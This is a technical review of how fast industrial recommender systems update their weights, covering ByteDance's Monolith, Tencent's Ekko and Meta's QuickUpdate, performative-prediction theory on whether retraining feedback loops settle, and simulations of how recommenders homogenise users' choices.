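If the service has 15 million daily users and divides their embeddings evenly among its servers, each server holds the embeddings of 15,000 users. A server failure therefore loses at most a day of updates for 0.1% of users, which averages 0.01% of users a day.

This is a good argument for saving money on snapshots, but it doesn't show that day-old weights are good enough in general. So few users are affected that even a severe loss of accuracy for them would barely change the overall AUC. The live test suggests that using day-old weights for everyone would do considerable harm, if its result is roughly right.

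The calculation also leaves out item embeddings. The failed server would presumably hold about a thousandth of the videos too, and each may be shown to many users. The model could lose everything it had learned about a video uploaded that morning. It would probably relearn a popular video's appeal quickly from new reactions, but a less popular one might take much longer.

### Does Monolith run TikTok?

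The product named in the Monolith paper is BytePlus Recommend, a recommendation service that ByteDance sells to other companies, though people often cite the paper as a description of TikTok's algorithm. Liu and colleagues write in the preprint that Monolith also runs on "some of the most important products in Bytedance", without naming them. That sentence is not in the workshop version.

The Next Platform, a trade publication, quoted the sentence about important products and speculated about how much Monolith could help TikTok, but noted that its use there was "not confirmed". *Real-time Recommendation System at ByteDance*, an engineer's notes on the paper, connects Monolith with TikTok's statement that its feed continuously learns from users' engagement. That statement gives no update interval, and it would also be true of a system that fed each new like into the model as an input but changed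 the weights once a day.

ByteDance may well use Monolith or something similar for TikTok, since it had built the system and had an obvious use for it. But the paper describes a general framework, and its only live comparison of online and batch training is for an ad model. It doesn't describe what TikTok's feed is optimised for, how much exploration it does or how often its weights change. Audits of the feed can show what users receive but can't easily reveal the update interval.

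### What has changed since 2022

ByteDance published part of Monolith's code a few days after the workshop. The README, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms (2024), presents real-time training as a way to capture "the latest hotspots" and help users discover new interests quickly. Those two aims could conflict, since a feed that reacts faster to what is already popular may leave less room for anything else. The experiments tested neither aim. By April 2025 the repository had 8,741 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, but its code had not been updated since November 2023. The Flink code for joining inputs with reactions is missing, as *Real-time Recommendation System at ByteDance* points out, so outsiders who want to rebuild the whole loop have to write that part.

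After the paper came out, ByteDance kept trying real-time training on more of its models. By August 2023 a growing number were using it experimentally in addition to offline updates, according to a conference talk by 毛 (2023), *Bytedance deep learning batch flow integrated training practice*. The company wanted to be able to switch freely between the two, partly to make better use of its computers.

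By 2025 ByteDance was training some of its largest models on a different system, which Chai and colleagues describe. It keeps dense and sparse parameters together on machines with graphics processors, rather than on separate parameter servers, and updates both at the same time. It stores embeddings for common features in the processors' own memory, those for less common features in the machines' main memory, and those for rare features on disk. The training data can come from storage or from a live stream. Chai and colleagues report that their models run in dozens of the company's services and reach billions of users, which is much stronger evidence of wide use than the Monolith paper provides.

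Dense parameters may still reach users more slowly than embeddings, because the two can be trained together but released on different schedules. Chai and colleagues do not give an update interval for the served model. They tested accuracy by training on 123 days of data and evaluating on the next seven, which gives little evidence of what updates within minutes would add.

Their model may also have less need for fast weight changes than earlier models did. It can take up to 10,000 of a user's past actions as input, and it uses the most recent ones to search the rest. Searching with the 100 most recent actions gave a higher AUC than searching with 100 spread evenly across the user's history. If ByteDance keeps that history up to date, a new like can influence the same user's next ranking before any weights change.

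Monolith trains and serves on separate groups of machines, which also limits how short the update lag can become. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) reports that moving new weights between the two groups still causes delays of several minutes in production systems. It proposes computing small, compressed updates on the serving machines, so that new weights don't have to cross the network between the groups. But training then competes with ranking for memory on machines that may have to answer 99% of requests within 20 milliseconds.

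## Tencent's Ekko and other systems that update within seconds

By 2022 Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, could send new weights from its training machines to servers in six data centres within seconds. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which holds hundreds of recommendation models, 40 terabytes in all, on 4,600 servers. More than a billion people a day use services that run on it, including short videos, search and advertising. To reach this speed, Tencent dropped the usual test of new weights before release, so Ekko has to catch harmful updates after they have begun to affect users' recommendations.

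### Why the usual route is slow

In the usual design, the training machines save a complete copy of the model, and the company tests its accuracy before sending it to every data centre. For a model of several terabytes, saving and testing take tens of minutes, and sending it over long-distance links takes about another dozen minutes. At Meta, updates once took three to six hours, according to an engineering account from @Scale (2025).

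Most of that traffic is unnecessary, since only about 3% of the parameters in Tencent's production models change in an hour. But the slow route averages out much of the noise, because each release combines hours of updates.

### How the servers update one another

Ekko still trains each model in one data centre, but the machines there don't have to send it to every other server. Instead, each server regularly requests the updates it is missing from another server. Ekko divides the parameters into groups called shards, and stamps each parameter with the time of its last change and the ID of the machine that made it. When two servers hold different values for a parameter, Ekko keeps the later one.

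Suppose a distant server needs the cooking video's new embedding. It requests a list of recently changed shards from another server and compares the list with its own records. For each shard that differs, it sends a short summary of the updates it already has. The other server returns the latest value of every parameter that has changed since those updates. If the embedding has changed forty times in the meantime, the other server sends only the latest version.

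In each data centre, one server per shard fetches updates from outside and the others copy from it, which keeps most traffic off the long-distance links. Sima and colleagues measured the effect of each part of the design in ten simulated data centres. Exchanging summaries alone took 76.3 seconds. Adding a list of recently changed parameters cut this to 27.4 seconds, skipping unchanged shards cut it to 6.0, and fetching through one server per shard in each data centre cut it to 2.6.

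In production, Ekko takes an average of 2.4 seconds to send changed weights. Its full update lag is longer, but Sima and colleagues do not report it.

### Which updates go first

When the network is busy, Ekko gives each update a priority:

p = (p_g + p_u) × p_m

Here p_g is the size of the update's gradient relative to the recent average, p_u is higher for parameters created recently, and p_m is the model's share of all requests. Updates with the highest priority go first. In a test, the team cut the bandwidth available for updates by 92% and prioritized only the top 1% of updates. A version without priorities recommended 2.3% fewer videos posted within the past hour.

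A new video tends to produce large gradients because the model still predicts reactions to it badly. When the network is busy, Ekko therefore probably prioritizes some of the estimates based on the least evidence. This helps new videos find an audience sooner, but any mistakes based on their first few viewers also spread sooner. The test counted new videos and did not measure such mistakes.

### Recognising a harmful update

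For each service, Ekko runs a baseline model on a small share of traffic, usually under 1%. The baseline trains on the same examples as the main model but several minutes later. If bad data damages the main model, the baseline will not have trained on that data yet, so people served by the two models should start to behave differently.

Ekko collects its signals from servers and users' phones. The signals include measures of engagement, such as the number of videos viewed and the time spent watching. Each service's developers can add their own measures and methods for detecting anomalies. A program called the model state manager uses the signals to label the model healthy, corrupted or uncertain. It reports an anomaly only after monitoring the signals for an extended period. This reduces false alarms, but a harmful model stays in use during that period.

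Suppose a faulty batch of records reaches the trainer at noon and lowers the scores of thousands of good videos. By 12:04, users served by the main model are watching 8% less than those served by the baseline, whose training data stops at 11:55. The manager labels the main model corrupted, redirects requests to a healthy model, and starts a rollback.

The rollback relies on a few "witness" servers, which receive the same updates as the others but log recent ones instead of applying them immediately. They apply logged updates only up to a time when the manager judged the model healthy, so they always hold a good version. In the example, that might be the version from 11:58.

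Ekko then stops training the damaged model and waits until its servers hold the same values. The witness servers compare those values with the good version and restore only the ones that differ. Each restored value gets a newer time stamp than the faulty one, because the servers would otherwise reject it as out of date. Ekko tests the restored model on a small amount of traffic and resumes training once the model's metrics return to normal.

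Undoing one minute of updates this way took 6.4 seconds, while reloading a complete saved copy took 1,157 seconds, or about 19 minutes. Neither figure includes the time needed to notice the problem or bring the servers into agreement. The team started the rollback by hand, so the test didn't measure how reliably or quickly Ekko recognises a harmful update. Restoring the weights also can't change what people saw before the rollback, and their reactions may still end up in the training data.

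### What the guard would miss

This guard is well suited to sudden faults but could miss gradual ones. If a feed narrowed slowly, with each user seeing 1% less variety every day while watch time crept up, the model would look healthy by watch time. Ekko might even flag an update that restored variety but reduced watch time as harmful and roll it back.

Developers could add variety to the list of signals, but the baseline is too recent to reveal a slow change. If variety changed by 1% a day, a baseline ten minutes behind would differ by about 0.007%, which a test on less than 1% of traffic is unlikely to detect. A slow fall in watch time would go undetected for the same reason. The baseline also learns from much the same reactions as the main model, so the feedback loop affects it in the same way a few minutes later.

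A baseline that was weeks old would differ more, but it would also perform worse because it was out of date. A better comparison, which Ekko's guard lacks, would be a group of users whose model keeps training, but on data from a feed with more exploration.

Weibo's WeiPS monitors prediction error to detect a failing model. Yu and colleagues test the model on each new example before training on it, which gives an up-to-date measure of accuracy without setting any data aside. The system compares a smoothed version of this measure with a threshold, because single readings can cause false alarms. If the model fails, the servers switch to an earlier saved version, either the latest stable one or the one with the best record. This could catch a broken model before users watch less. But a narrow feed may be easier to predict than a varied one. If so, prediction error would fall as the feed narrowed,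 and this check would miss the problem.

### What twenty minutes are worth

Tencent measured the value of fresh training data in a fifteen-day live test on a short-video service. The team made two copies of the ranking model and gave each 1% of the traffic for training and recommendations. The only intended difference was that one copy received its training data twenty minutes late.

Videos posted within the past hour made up a 3.8% larger share of the fresher copy's recommendations. Its users spent 1.7% more time browsing videos, and 2.2% more of them opened the comments. Sima and colleagues consider gains of 1 to 3% significant for this kind of system, though they give no margins of error.

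This is close to the comparison that Monolith's tests lacked, since the two versions differed in their delay and each could learn from the results of its own recommendations. It is good evidence that a shorter delay changes what people see. But the larger share of new videos doesn't show amplification. The delayed version had no reactions to a video for the first twenty minutes after it was posted, so it would have recommended fewer new videos even if neither version amplified anything. Sima and colleagues report no measure of concentration or variety that could reveal amplification.

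*Kraken* (Xie, Ren and colleagues, 2020) reports a Kuaishou test with a much larger difference in freshness, between a model that updated every five minutes and one that stopped training when the test began. Within an hour, the frozen model's AUC had fallen by 4.7%, while the other's stayed steady. In ByteDance's replay of ad clicks, a model frozen for up to two days fell behind one that kept training by less than a tenth as much.

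Short videos may go out of date faster than ads. But the Kraken test was live, so its AUCs may be hard to compare for the same reason as those in ByteDance's live test. Kraken can send each embedding as soon as it changes and the dense parameters every few seconds. The test doesn't show whether that is better than sending updates every five minutes.

### Sending only the weights that matter most

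Sending every changed embedding would save much less at Meta than at Tencent. In *QuickUpdate*, Matam, Ramezani and colleagues (2024) found that 58% of one of Meta's largest models changed within ten minutes. The figure for a particularly active model at Tencent was 4.3%.

QuickUpdate therefore ranks the embeddings. The training software keeps a running average of each embedding's past squared gradients, and QuickUpdate measures how much that average has changed since the last update. Every ten minutes it sends the 5% of embeddings with the largest changes, along with all the dense parameters. Every six hours it sends the whole model, apart from embeddings that have hardly changed in training.

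The team tested this on recorded data, so the results cover accuracy but not effects on users. Accuracy, measured by normalised entropy, was more than 0.6% worse when the served weights were seven hours old than when they were completely fresh. With QuickUpdate, the average accuracy loss stayed below 0.01%, the most Meta was willing to accept. Sending the full model every ten minutes would have used more than thirteen times the bandwidth.

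The ranking determines which embeddings are updated quickly. It probably favours active users and popular items, while the embedding of a rarely shown item may wait up to six hours for an update. If the last full release left out an item as inactive, its embedding cannot return until the next full release, even if interest in it suddenly rises. Ekko instead puts recently created parameters near the front of the queue. Two companies could therefore both release weights every few minutes and still give a new video very different chances of being recommended.

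### Where the benefit levels off

In Meta's tests, sending 5% or 10% of the embeddings improved accuracy over a stale model by nearly the same amount, while sending 1% gave a smaller gain.

There is less evidence on how much shorter delays help. In Monolith's replay, updating more often than once an hour helped little, but Tencent's live test still found a benefit from removing a twenty-minute delay. Both results could be right, because the replay measured accuracy on old ad clicks and the live test measured engagement with new videos. Neither these tests nor those of Kraken and QuickUpdate compared updates every few seconds with updates every few minutes, so the benefit of that last and most difficult reduction in delay has not been measured separately.

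Sending weights faster may also make little difference to the full update lag, as at Weibo. *CS3* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an online-training cycle for ads at Kuaishou that usually takes less than an hour and often about thirty minutes. If sending the weights took one minute, cutting that to two seconds would shorten a thirty-minute cycle by about 3%. CS3 raised advertising revenue by up to 8.4%, but through a new model design, not fresher weights.

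The table shows how soon each system sends new weights and, where its engineers report it, the full update lag.

| System | When new weights reach the servers | Full update lag | Parameters sent | Measured benefit of freshness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ekko (Tencent) | 2.4 seconds after training changes them | Not reported | All that have changed | 1.7% more browsing time than with training data 20 minutes late |
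| WeiPS (Weibo) | Within seconds | Minutes | All that have changed | Not reported |
| Kraken (Kuaishou) | Embeddings when they change; dense parameters every few seconds | Not reported | Changed embeddings; all dense parameters | AUC steady with five-minute updates, but down 4.7% in an hour without updates |
| Monolith (ByteDance) | Embeddings about every minute; dense parameters daily | Not reported | Changed embeddings; all dense parameters | AUC up to 0.37 points higher than without updates, in a replay |
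| QuickUpdate (Meta) | Partial update every 10 minutes; full update every 6 hours | Not reported | Top 5% of embeddings and all dense parameters; whole model in full updates | Loss below 0.01% on average, against over 0.6% with weights 7 hours old |
| CS3 (Kuaishou ads) | Periodically; interval not reported | Often about 30 minutes, usually under an hour | All | Not measured |

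## How often to deploy a model that changes its own data

Moving from daily to hourly updates shortens the update interval, and it may also shorten the data memory if each update relies mostly on the latest reactions. These two changes have very different effects on a feedback loop.

### Two equally good videos

In this example with invented numbers, videos A and B are equally good, but by chance A gets 51% of the impressions they share. The log-odds of A's share are ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.040, and would be zero if the shares were equal. Suppose people click slightly more often on whatever the app displays more prominently, so that each retraining on one day's data multiplies A's log-odds by 1.2, a factor called the loop gain. A week of daily retraining multiplies the log-odds by 1.2⁷ = 3.58, which raises A's share to 53.6%.

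If the model updates every hour but keeps a memory of about a day, each update moves it only 1/24 of the way towards where it would be if fitted to the latest data alone. The log-odds therefore grow by a factor of 1 + 0.2/24 each hour. After 168 hours they have grown by a factor of about 4.03, and A's share is 54.0%. Updating every second would hardly change this, because the growth over 168 hours can't exceed a factor of e^1.4, or about 4.06.

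If the model instead retrains every hour on the last hour's data alone, with the same gain of 1.2 per pass, A reaches 99% in about 26 hours. With daily retraining, that would take about 26 days.

The gain may also be below 1. If people tire of whatever they see most, each full retraining might multiply the log-odds by 0.8. A week of daily retraining then shrinks A's accidental lead to about a fifth. Hourly retraining on the last hour's data does the same in seven hours.

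| Updates | Data memory | A's share after a week, gain 1.2 | A's share after a week, gain 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | One day | 53.6% | 50.2% |
| Hourly | About one day | 54.0% | 50.2% |
| Hourly | One hour | Over 99.9% | 50.0% |

Updating 24 times as often added only 0.4 points to A's share. Also cutting the memory to an hour made the loop run 24 times as fast, whether it was amplifying a lead or removing one.

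In online training, the step size largely determines how far back a model's memory goes, because larger steps give recent examples more weight. Google's click model took much larger steps for new ads than for established ones, so its memory for a new ad covered far fewer impressions. A fast loop could do the most harm by reacting to chance results in a new ad's first impressions.

The illustration leaves out the noise in small samples. An hour has about 1/24 of a day's impressions, so random errors in hourly click rates are about five times as large as in daily ones. A model with a short memory would therefore start from larger accidental leads and amplify them sooner.

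It also leaves out new items and late reactions such as purchases, which would slow each pass. New videos would keep interrupting A's rise, though a video that stays current for two days could go through 48 hourly passes but only two daily ones. The assumption that an hour's data produces the same gain as a day's is also strong.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when a loop like this settles. A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. They write θ for a model's weights and D(θ) for the data that people produce while that model is in service. The function D is the distribution map. Each retraining picks the weights that minimise the average loss ℓ on the data the last model produced:

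θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

Whether this settles depends on three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the weights move by 1. Perdomo and colleagues measure the data's movement by earth mover's distance, the least average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into another.
- The smoothness β limits how much the gradient of the loss can change when a data point moves by 1.
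- The strong convexity γ is the least curvature of the loss. The higher it is, the more firmly a given dataset fixes the best weights.

If two models differ by a distance of 1, their data differ by at most ε, so their gradients differ by at most εβ. The curvature then keeps the next pair of models within εβ/γ of each other, so the loop gain is at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, each retraining brings the models closer together, and they converge on a single model. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions on ε, β and γ is not met.

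The biased coin example also works for cooking videos. Suppose that without the recommender's influence, one group of users would finish these videos 60% of the time and another group 40%. The model predicts 50% plus some number of points for the first group and 50% minus the same number for the second. Each point it adds or subtracts moves that group's actual finish rate by a fifth of a point in the same direction.

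The model starts by predicting 50% for everyone. Retraining moves its prediction for the first group to 60%, then 62%, 62.4% and 62.48%, approaching 62.5%. The distance left falls to a fifth each time, so the loop gain is 0.2. (With squared loss and only users' choices moving, β/γ is 1, so the gain equals ε.)

### A stable model can still amplify

At 62.5% the model is performatively stable, meaning retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. Its predictions are also correct. But the first group is now 12.5 points from the middle instead of 10, and the second group has moved just as far the other way.

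In a linear loop like this one, a real difference ends up 1/(1 − gain) times its original size. A gain of 0.8 would eventually make it five times as large. A gain below 1 removes accidental leads between equally good videos but still enlarges real differences between videos or users. The formula does not include the update interval, so faster retraining brings the system to the same end point sooner, as long as it does not change the gain.

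Stable models also differ from optimal ones. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss on the data it produces. In the cooking example, it predicts 66.7% for the first group, who then finish 63.3% of the videos. Although the prediction is too high, the squared loss is slightly lower than at the stable point (0.2333 against 0.2344) because the exaggeration makes people's choices more predictable. Ordinary retraining doesn't take this effect into account, since it treats the data as given. A system that tested different models on users and kept the one with the lowest error might benefit from it.

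*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) applies similar reasoning to watch time. Suppose the time people spend on a video is s + b × (predicted time), where s reflects the video's quality and b measures how much promotion adds. If b is between 0 and 1, the prediction settles at s/(1 − b) after enough retraining. The ranking then follows quality if b is the same for every video, but can depart from it if b varies. For example, a video with s = 10 seconds and b = 0.5 settles at 20 seconds, while a worse one with s = 9 and b = 0.6 settles at 22.5 and ranks above it.

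Hardt's remedy is regularisation, a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, which lowers the loop gain from b to b/(1 + δ). With δ = 1, the two videos settle at 6.7 and 6.4 seconds and the better one ranks first again. A strong enough penalty makes retraining converge even when b is well above 1. But the penalty also makes the predictions too low. The true watch times are 1 + δ times the predicted ones, or double when δ = 1. This does no harm if the system only sorts videos by the predictions, but it would be a problem in an ad auction that needs accurate click rates.

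The same paper gives a way to measure the gain from three successive versions of a model. In the cooking example, the prediction rose by 2 points and then by 0.4, so the gain is 0.4/2 = 0.2. This works only if nothing else is changing. In a live feed, tastes and videos change all the time, so the ratio reflects those changes as well as the model's influence.

### Deploying after every example or after many

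Perdomo and colleagues assume that each retraining uses all the data its predecessor produced. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) studies when to release new weights for a model that learns from one example at a time. Greedy deployment releases the new weights after every gradient step. Lazy deployment takes many steps on data from the released model before replacing it.

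Both methods converge to the stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. For greedy deployment, the expected squared distance from the stable model falls in proportion to 1/k after k releases. The bound on this distance has (γ − εβ)² in its denominator, so it grows sharply as feedback strengthens. With β = γ = 1, raising ε from 0.2 to 0.9 makes that squared term 64 times smaller.

Lazy deployment needs fewer releases but more data. Suppose the target squared distance is 0.0001. Ignoring constants, greedy deployment needs about 10,000 examples and as many releases. A lazy schedule that uses k² examples before the kth release needs about 100 releases but a few hundred thousand examples.

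The team tested both methods on a simple task, estimating the mean of numbers whose true mean is 10 + εθ when the model's estimate is θ. Greedy deployment did better when feedback was weak (small ε), and lazy deployment did better when it was strong. Lazy schedules with shorter gaps between releases progressed faster early on, but those with longer gaps did better in the end. The results were similar in a simulation of loan applicants who adjust their records to suit a bank's model. Greedy deployment was better at ε = 0.001, and lazy deployment was much better at ε = 100, which is far outside the range where theory guarantees that either method converges.

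These experiments varied step size as well as the release schedule. In the first task, with ε at 0.9, the theory's formula gives the greedy method first steps only about a tenth as large as the lazy method's. In the strong-feedback loan test, both methods began with equal steps, but the steps kept shrinking under greedy deployment and were reset after each release under lazy deployment. Step size affects how long old data influences the model, so some of the difference between the methods may come from that rather than from the time between releases.

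Online recommenders fall between the two methods. Monolith trains on about a minute of examples from many users before it releases new embeddings, so it is lazy by this definition, but its intervals are very short.

### When the world changes too

Neither experiment includes outside change, the main reason companies want fast updates. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) adds it by assuming that a fraction α of the data comes from a source that may drift but that the model doesn't affect. This lowers the ceiling on the loop gain from εβ/γ to (1 − α)εβ/γ. If a quarter of the data is unaffected, a ceiling of 1.2 falls to 0.9, and retraining settles when it might otherwise have diverged.

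A recommender could collect such data through exploration, by showing some randomly chosen items. This would only partly help if people's reactions to those items reflected habits that the feed had helped form.

Data that the model doesn't affect is most useful when it changes slowly. In Lee and Zrnic's credit simulation, a larger share of this data improved results when its source stayed fixed but worsened them when the source jumped at random each round. Keeping old data for a long time involves a similar trade-off, since old examples stabilize the model only while they remain accurate.

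Lee and Zrnic also compare greedy and lazy deployment in a drifting world. Their guarantee for greedy deployment is weaker, but they don't know whether greedy deployment is actually worse or whether the difference comes from a limit of their proof.

### When users respond gradually

The theory so far assumes that people respond fully to each new model before the next one arrives, and that nothing earlier affects their behaviour. These assumptions are implausible for a feed whose weights change every minute. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the next round's data depend on people's current behaviour as well as on the model.

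In one version, people move a fixed fraction of the way towards their full response each round. If that fraction is a tenth, a linear loop with a full-response gain of 0.6 has a gain per round of 1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.96, so errors fade much more slowly. A full-response gain of 1.2 becomes 1.02, so errors that would grow also do so more slowly. If a company retrains ten times as often, users move about a tenth as far between releases, and the outcome after a month is nearly the same. Slow user responses therefore limit how far a shorter update interval can speed up either the fading or the growth of errors.

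Habits can also add to the model's influence. In an example from Brown and colleagues, behaviour in the next round is

1 + ε × (current behaviour) + ε × (model's prediction)

Retraining sets the prediction equal to current behaviour, so past behaviour affects the next round through both habit and the prediction, and the gain is 2ε. With ε = 0.6, the gain is 1.2 and behaviour moves further every round, whereas the loop would settle, with a gain of 0.6, if only the prediction mattered. Habit therefore tightens the general condition for convergence from εβ/γ < 1 to ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

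A company might wait for users to adjust before it retrains. Brown and colleagues tested this in a loan simulation with three groups, one responding to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. The model usually settled after fewer retrainings when they retrained it every third round, once all the groups had caught up. But in every setting they tried, it settled sooner in elapsed time when they retrained it every round. Waiting didn't clearly help the slow groups. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group got 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest with retraining every round, and 2.1% more with retraining every third round.

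### Overcorrection and runaway

The ratio εβ/γ limits the size of the gain but doesn't determine its direction. A loop can run away, with each pass adding to a lead, or overcorrect, with each pass replacing an error with a larger one in the opposite direction. Frequent small updates help much more with overcorrection than with runaway.

Suppose a platform promotes a video heavily whenever its predicted click rate is 50% or more, and heavy promotion puts everyone off clicking. Below 50%, the few people who see the video all click. If the model is fully retrained at each update, its prediction alternates between 0% and 100% forever, as Perdomo and colleagues show in an abstract version of this example. A model that moves only 5% of the way toward the observed click rate at each update would go from 52% to 49.4%, then to 51.9%, and stay near 50%.

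If the full-retraining gain is g and each update moves the model a fraction s of the way to the fully retrained one, each update multiplies the error by 1 + s(g − 1). With g = −1.2, full retraining produces growing swings, but with s = 1/24 the factor is 0.91 and the error dies out. With g = 1.2, the factor stays above 1 however small the steps are, so smaller steps slow the error's growth but don't stop it.

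Training on more past data works in a similar way. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that training on the average of the last two rounds of data can improve convergence compared with using only the latest round. In the two-video illustration, averaging two days would cut the growth in A's log-odds from 20% a day to 13%. If the gain were −1.2 instead, the swings would shrink by about 23% a day with the same averaging.

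Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a much more general result about gradual learning that covers every no-regret algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. Online gradient descent qualifies when the loss is convex. If the operator chooses at random among the successive models, no fixed model would have done appreciably better on the data those models produced. The proof requires no assumptions about how people respond to predictions, so the result holds even if their responses jump suddenly, and for feedback of any strength.

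They present this as an explanation of why common algorithms prevent runaway loops, by which they mean an endless need to retrain. The guarantee doesn't rule out concentration. A feed that gives video A 99% of the impressions could satisfy it, as long as the models predict clicks well on that feed.

### What fails in a deep recommender

The loss is not strongly convex when a model multiplies two learned embeddings. Reversing the sign of every number in both the user's embedding and the video's leaves their dot product unchanged, so two different sets of weights fit the data equally well. The point halfway between them, where every number is zero, fits worse, whereas under a strongly convex loss it would fit better. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of the problem by letting the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its weights.

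The sensitivity condition fails too, because a page shows a limited number of videos. A tiny change in score can move a video from tenth to eleventh and off the page, which changes its impressions abruptly. The distribution map doesn't stay fixed either, because new videos arrive and users remember what they have seen. Online training also takes a few steps at a time instead of finding the best weights for each batch.

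These conditions guarantee convergence, but a loop can settle without them, so none of this shows that real recommenders run away. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues put the threshold for ε at about 0.01 in their loan simulation, but retraining still converged at ε = 25 in the version that Brown and colleagues adapted. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows, however, that in the worst case, finding a stable model just past the threshold can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which researchers doubt that any efficient method exists.

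A second paper by Farina and Perdomo, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), studies how few releases are enough if the operator may mix several models. For a convex loss, their method needs roughly d log(1/ε) releases, where d is the number of weights and ε is now the acceptable error. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the acceptable error is very small. They have in mind a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

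A recommender with a billion weights, however, would need billions of releases by this method, which would take thousands of years at one a minute. Online gradient descent needs about 1/ε² releases for a convex loss. Ignoring constants, that is 10,000 releases for an error of 0.01, and Monolith makes that many in a week. The constants may be large and a deep recommender's loss isn't convex, so neither figure predicts how a real system would behave.

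## Simulations of repeated retraining: from Chaney and colleagues to 2026

The theory of performative prediction gives conditions under which retraining settles, but it doesn't predict how similar a recommender's users will become. Researchers have mostly studied that question with simulations. They invent users with known tastes, let a recommender learn from the users' choices, and repeat the cycle many times.

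### A hundred users with fixed tastes

In the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, 100 users choose from a catalogue that gains ten new items at every step. Each user has a fixed utility between 0 and 1 for every item and knows nearly all of it in advance, 98% on average. The recommender has to infer these utilities from past choices. At each step every user picks one item they haven't had before, the one with the highest value of

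known utility × rank^(−0.8)

where rank is the item's place in the recommended order. The second factor is 1 for the top item, 0.57 for the next and 0.16 for the tenth. Suppose a user would get 0.5 from the video at the top and 0.8 from the one below it. The user takes the top one, because 0.8 × 0.57 is only 0.46.

The recommender influences users only through this ordering. Their tastes stay the same, so if their choices become more alike, it is because they settle for items near the top of the list.

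Four of the six recommenders learn from choices. Popularity ranking puts the most chosen items first. Content filtering matches the attributes of items to each user's past choices, and social filtering recommends what a user's connections have chosen. Matrix factorization learns an embedding for every user and item. The other two are benchmarks. One ranks items at random, and the "ideal" one ranks them by true utility. The simulation mixes new items into every list at random, to represent things people find without the recommender's help. Chaney and colleagues averaged their results over ten random seeds.

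### Measuring overlap and concentration

The Jaccard index measures how much two users' choices overlap. It is the number of items both have chosen, divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen. Chaney and colleagues paired each user with the user most similar to them according to the recommender, calculated the pair's index, and subtracted the index the same pair would have under ideal recommendations. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so a positive difference means the pair's choices overlap more than their tastes justify.

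The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly choices are spread across items. If n items are sorted from least to most chosen, and cᵢ users chose item i, it is

G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)cᵢ / (n Σᵢ cᵢ)

This is 0 if all items are equally popular and approaches 1 if a single item in a large catalogue gets every choice.

Suppose four users each watch two of four videos. If Ana and Ben watch videos 1 and 2 while Carla and Dev watch 3 and 4, every video has two viewers and the Gini coefficient is 0. But each user watches the same videos as another user, so the Jaccard index for the closest pairs is 1. If the users instead watch 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 1, the Gini coefficient is still 0, but the Jaccard index falls to 1/3. If everyone watches video 1 and their second videos are 2, 2, 3 and 4, the Gini coefficient rises to 0.31.

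A recommender can make users' choices more alike without concentrating them on a few popular items. In the simulation, matrix factorization and content filtering produced similar overlap between users' choices, but matrix factorization spread those choices less evenly across items.

### Training once or at every step

Chaney and colleagues compared training recommenders once with retraining them at every step. With a single training, users became slightly more alike than they would have under ideal recommendations, but this difference later disappeared. With repeated training, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than ideal recommendations would have. The difference kept growing with more cycles, without matching gains in utility. Users who got less utility relative to the ideal also tended to be more homogenized. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a model with few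 dimensions may represent unusual tastes poorly. They show these results in charts and don't give numbers for the size of the effects.

The two versions of the simulation differ in how long the recommender runs as well as in how often the model trains. Each begins with a start-up period in which users see only new items in random order. This period lasts 50 steps in the version with one training, leaving 50 steps under the recommender. In the version with repeated training, it lasts 10 steps, leaving 90.

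That difference alone can change the measured overlap a lot. Suppose two users never choose the same item during start-up and always do so afterwards. With 50 start-up steps and 50 later ones, they share 50 items out of 150, a Jaccard index of 0.33. With 10 and 90, they share 90 out of 110, or 0.82. Subtracting the ideal value doesn't solve the problem. If ideal recommendations would have led them to share half of their later choices, the excess is 0.19 in the first case and 0.53 in the second, though the recommender treated the users the same way in both.

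The versions also differ in which items the model can recommend. A model trained once, at step 50, can rank only the 500 items that existed then. Since users never choose the same item twice, they use up the best of those and may turn to the new items the simulation mixes in at random. The ideal recommender has the same limit, so its users would do the same. This could partly explain why the excess overlap fades, whether or not retraining causes homogenization.

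The comparison is therefore between repeated retraining and almost none, and the two conditions also differ in other ways. It supports the idea that choices become more alike when a model's outputs feed back into its weights, but it doesn't show whether training at every step is worse than training at every tenth step.

### A replication without the original code

Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021), in *T-RECS*, repeated the experiment from its published description, using their own open-source simulation software. They ran 400 trials of each recommender in each version, with 100 steps per trial. The number of steps matches both of the original schedules, although the original paper mentions 1,000 time intervals in one place.

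Their results were broadly similar. Homogenization was much greater with repeated training than with a single training, after which it usually rose at first, then fell or grew more slowly. The original finding is therefore unlikely to have resulted from the choice of ten random seeds or a programming error.

The replication is less independent than it sounds. The published description was ambiguous on several points, such as whether a new item stayed in a user's list after its first appearance, so Lucherini and colleagues tried several readings and kept the one whose results came closest to the original. They also kept the same start-up periods and limits on new items, so their comparison has the same problems when used as evidence about speed. They didn't retest the findings on utility or the concentration of choices.

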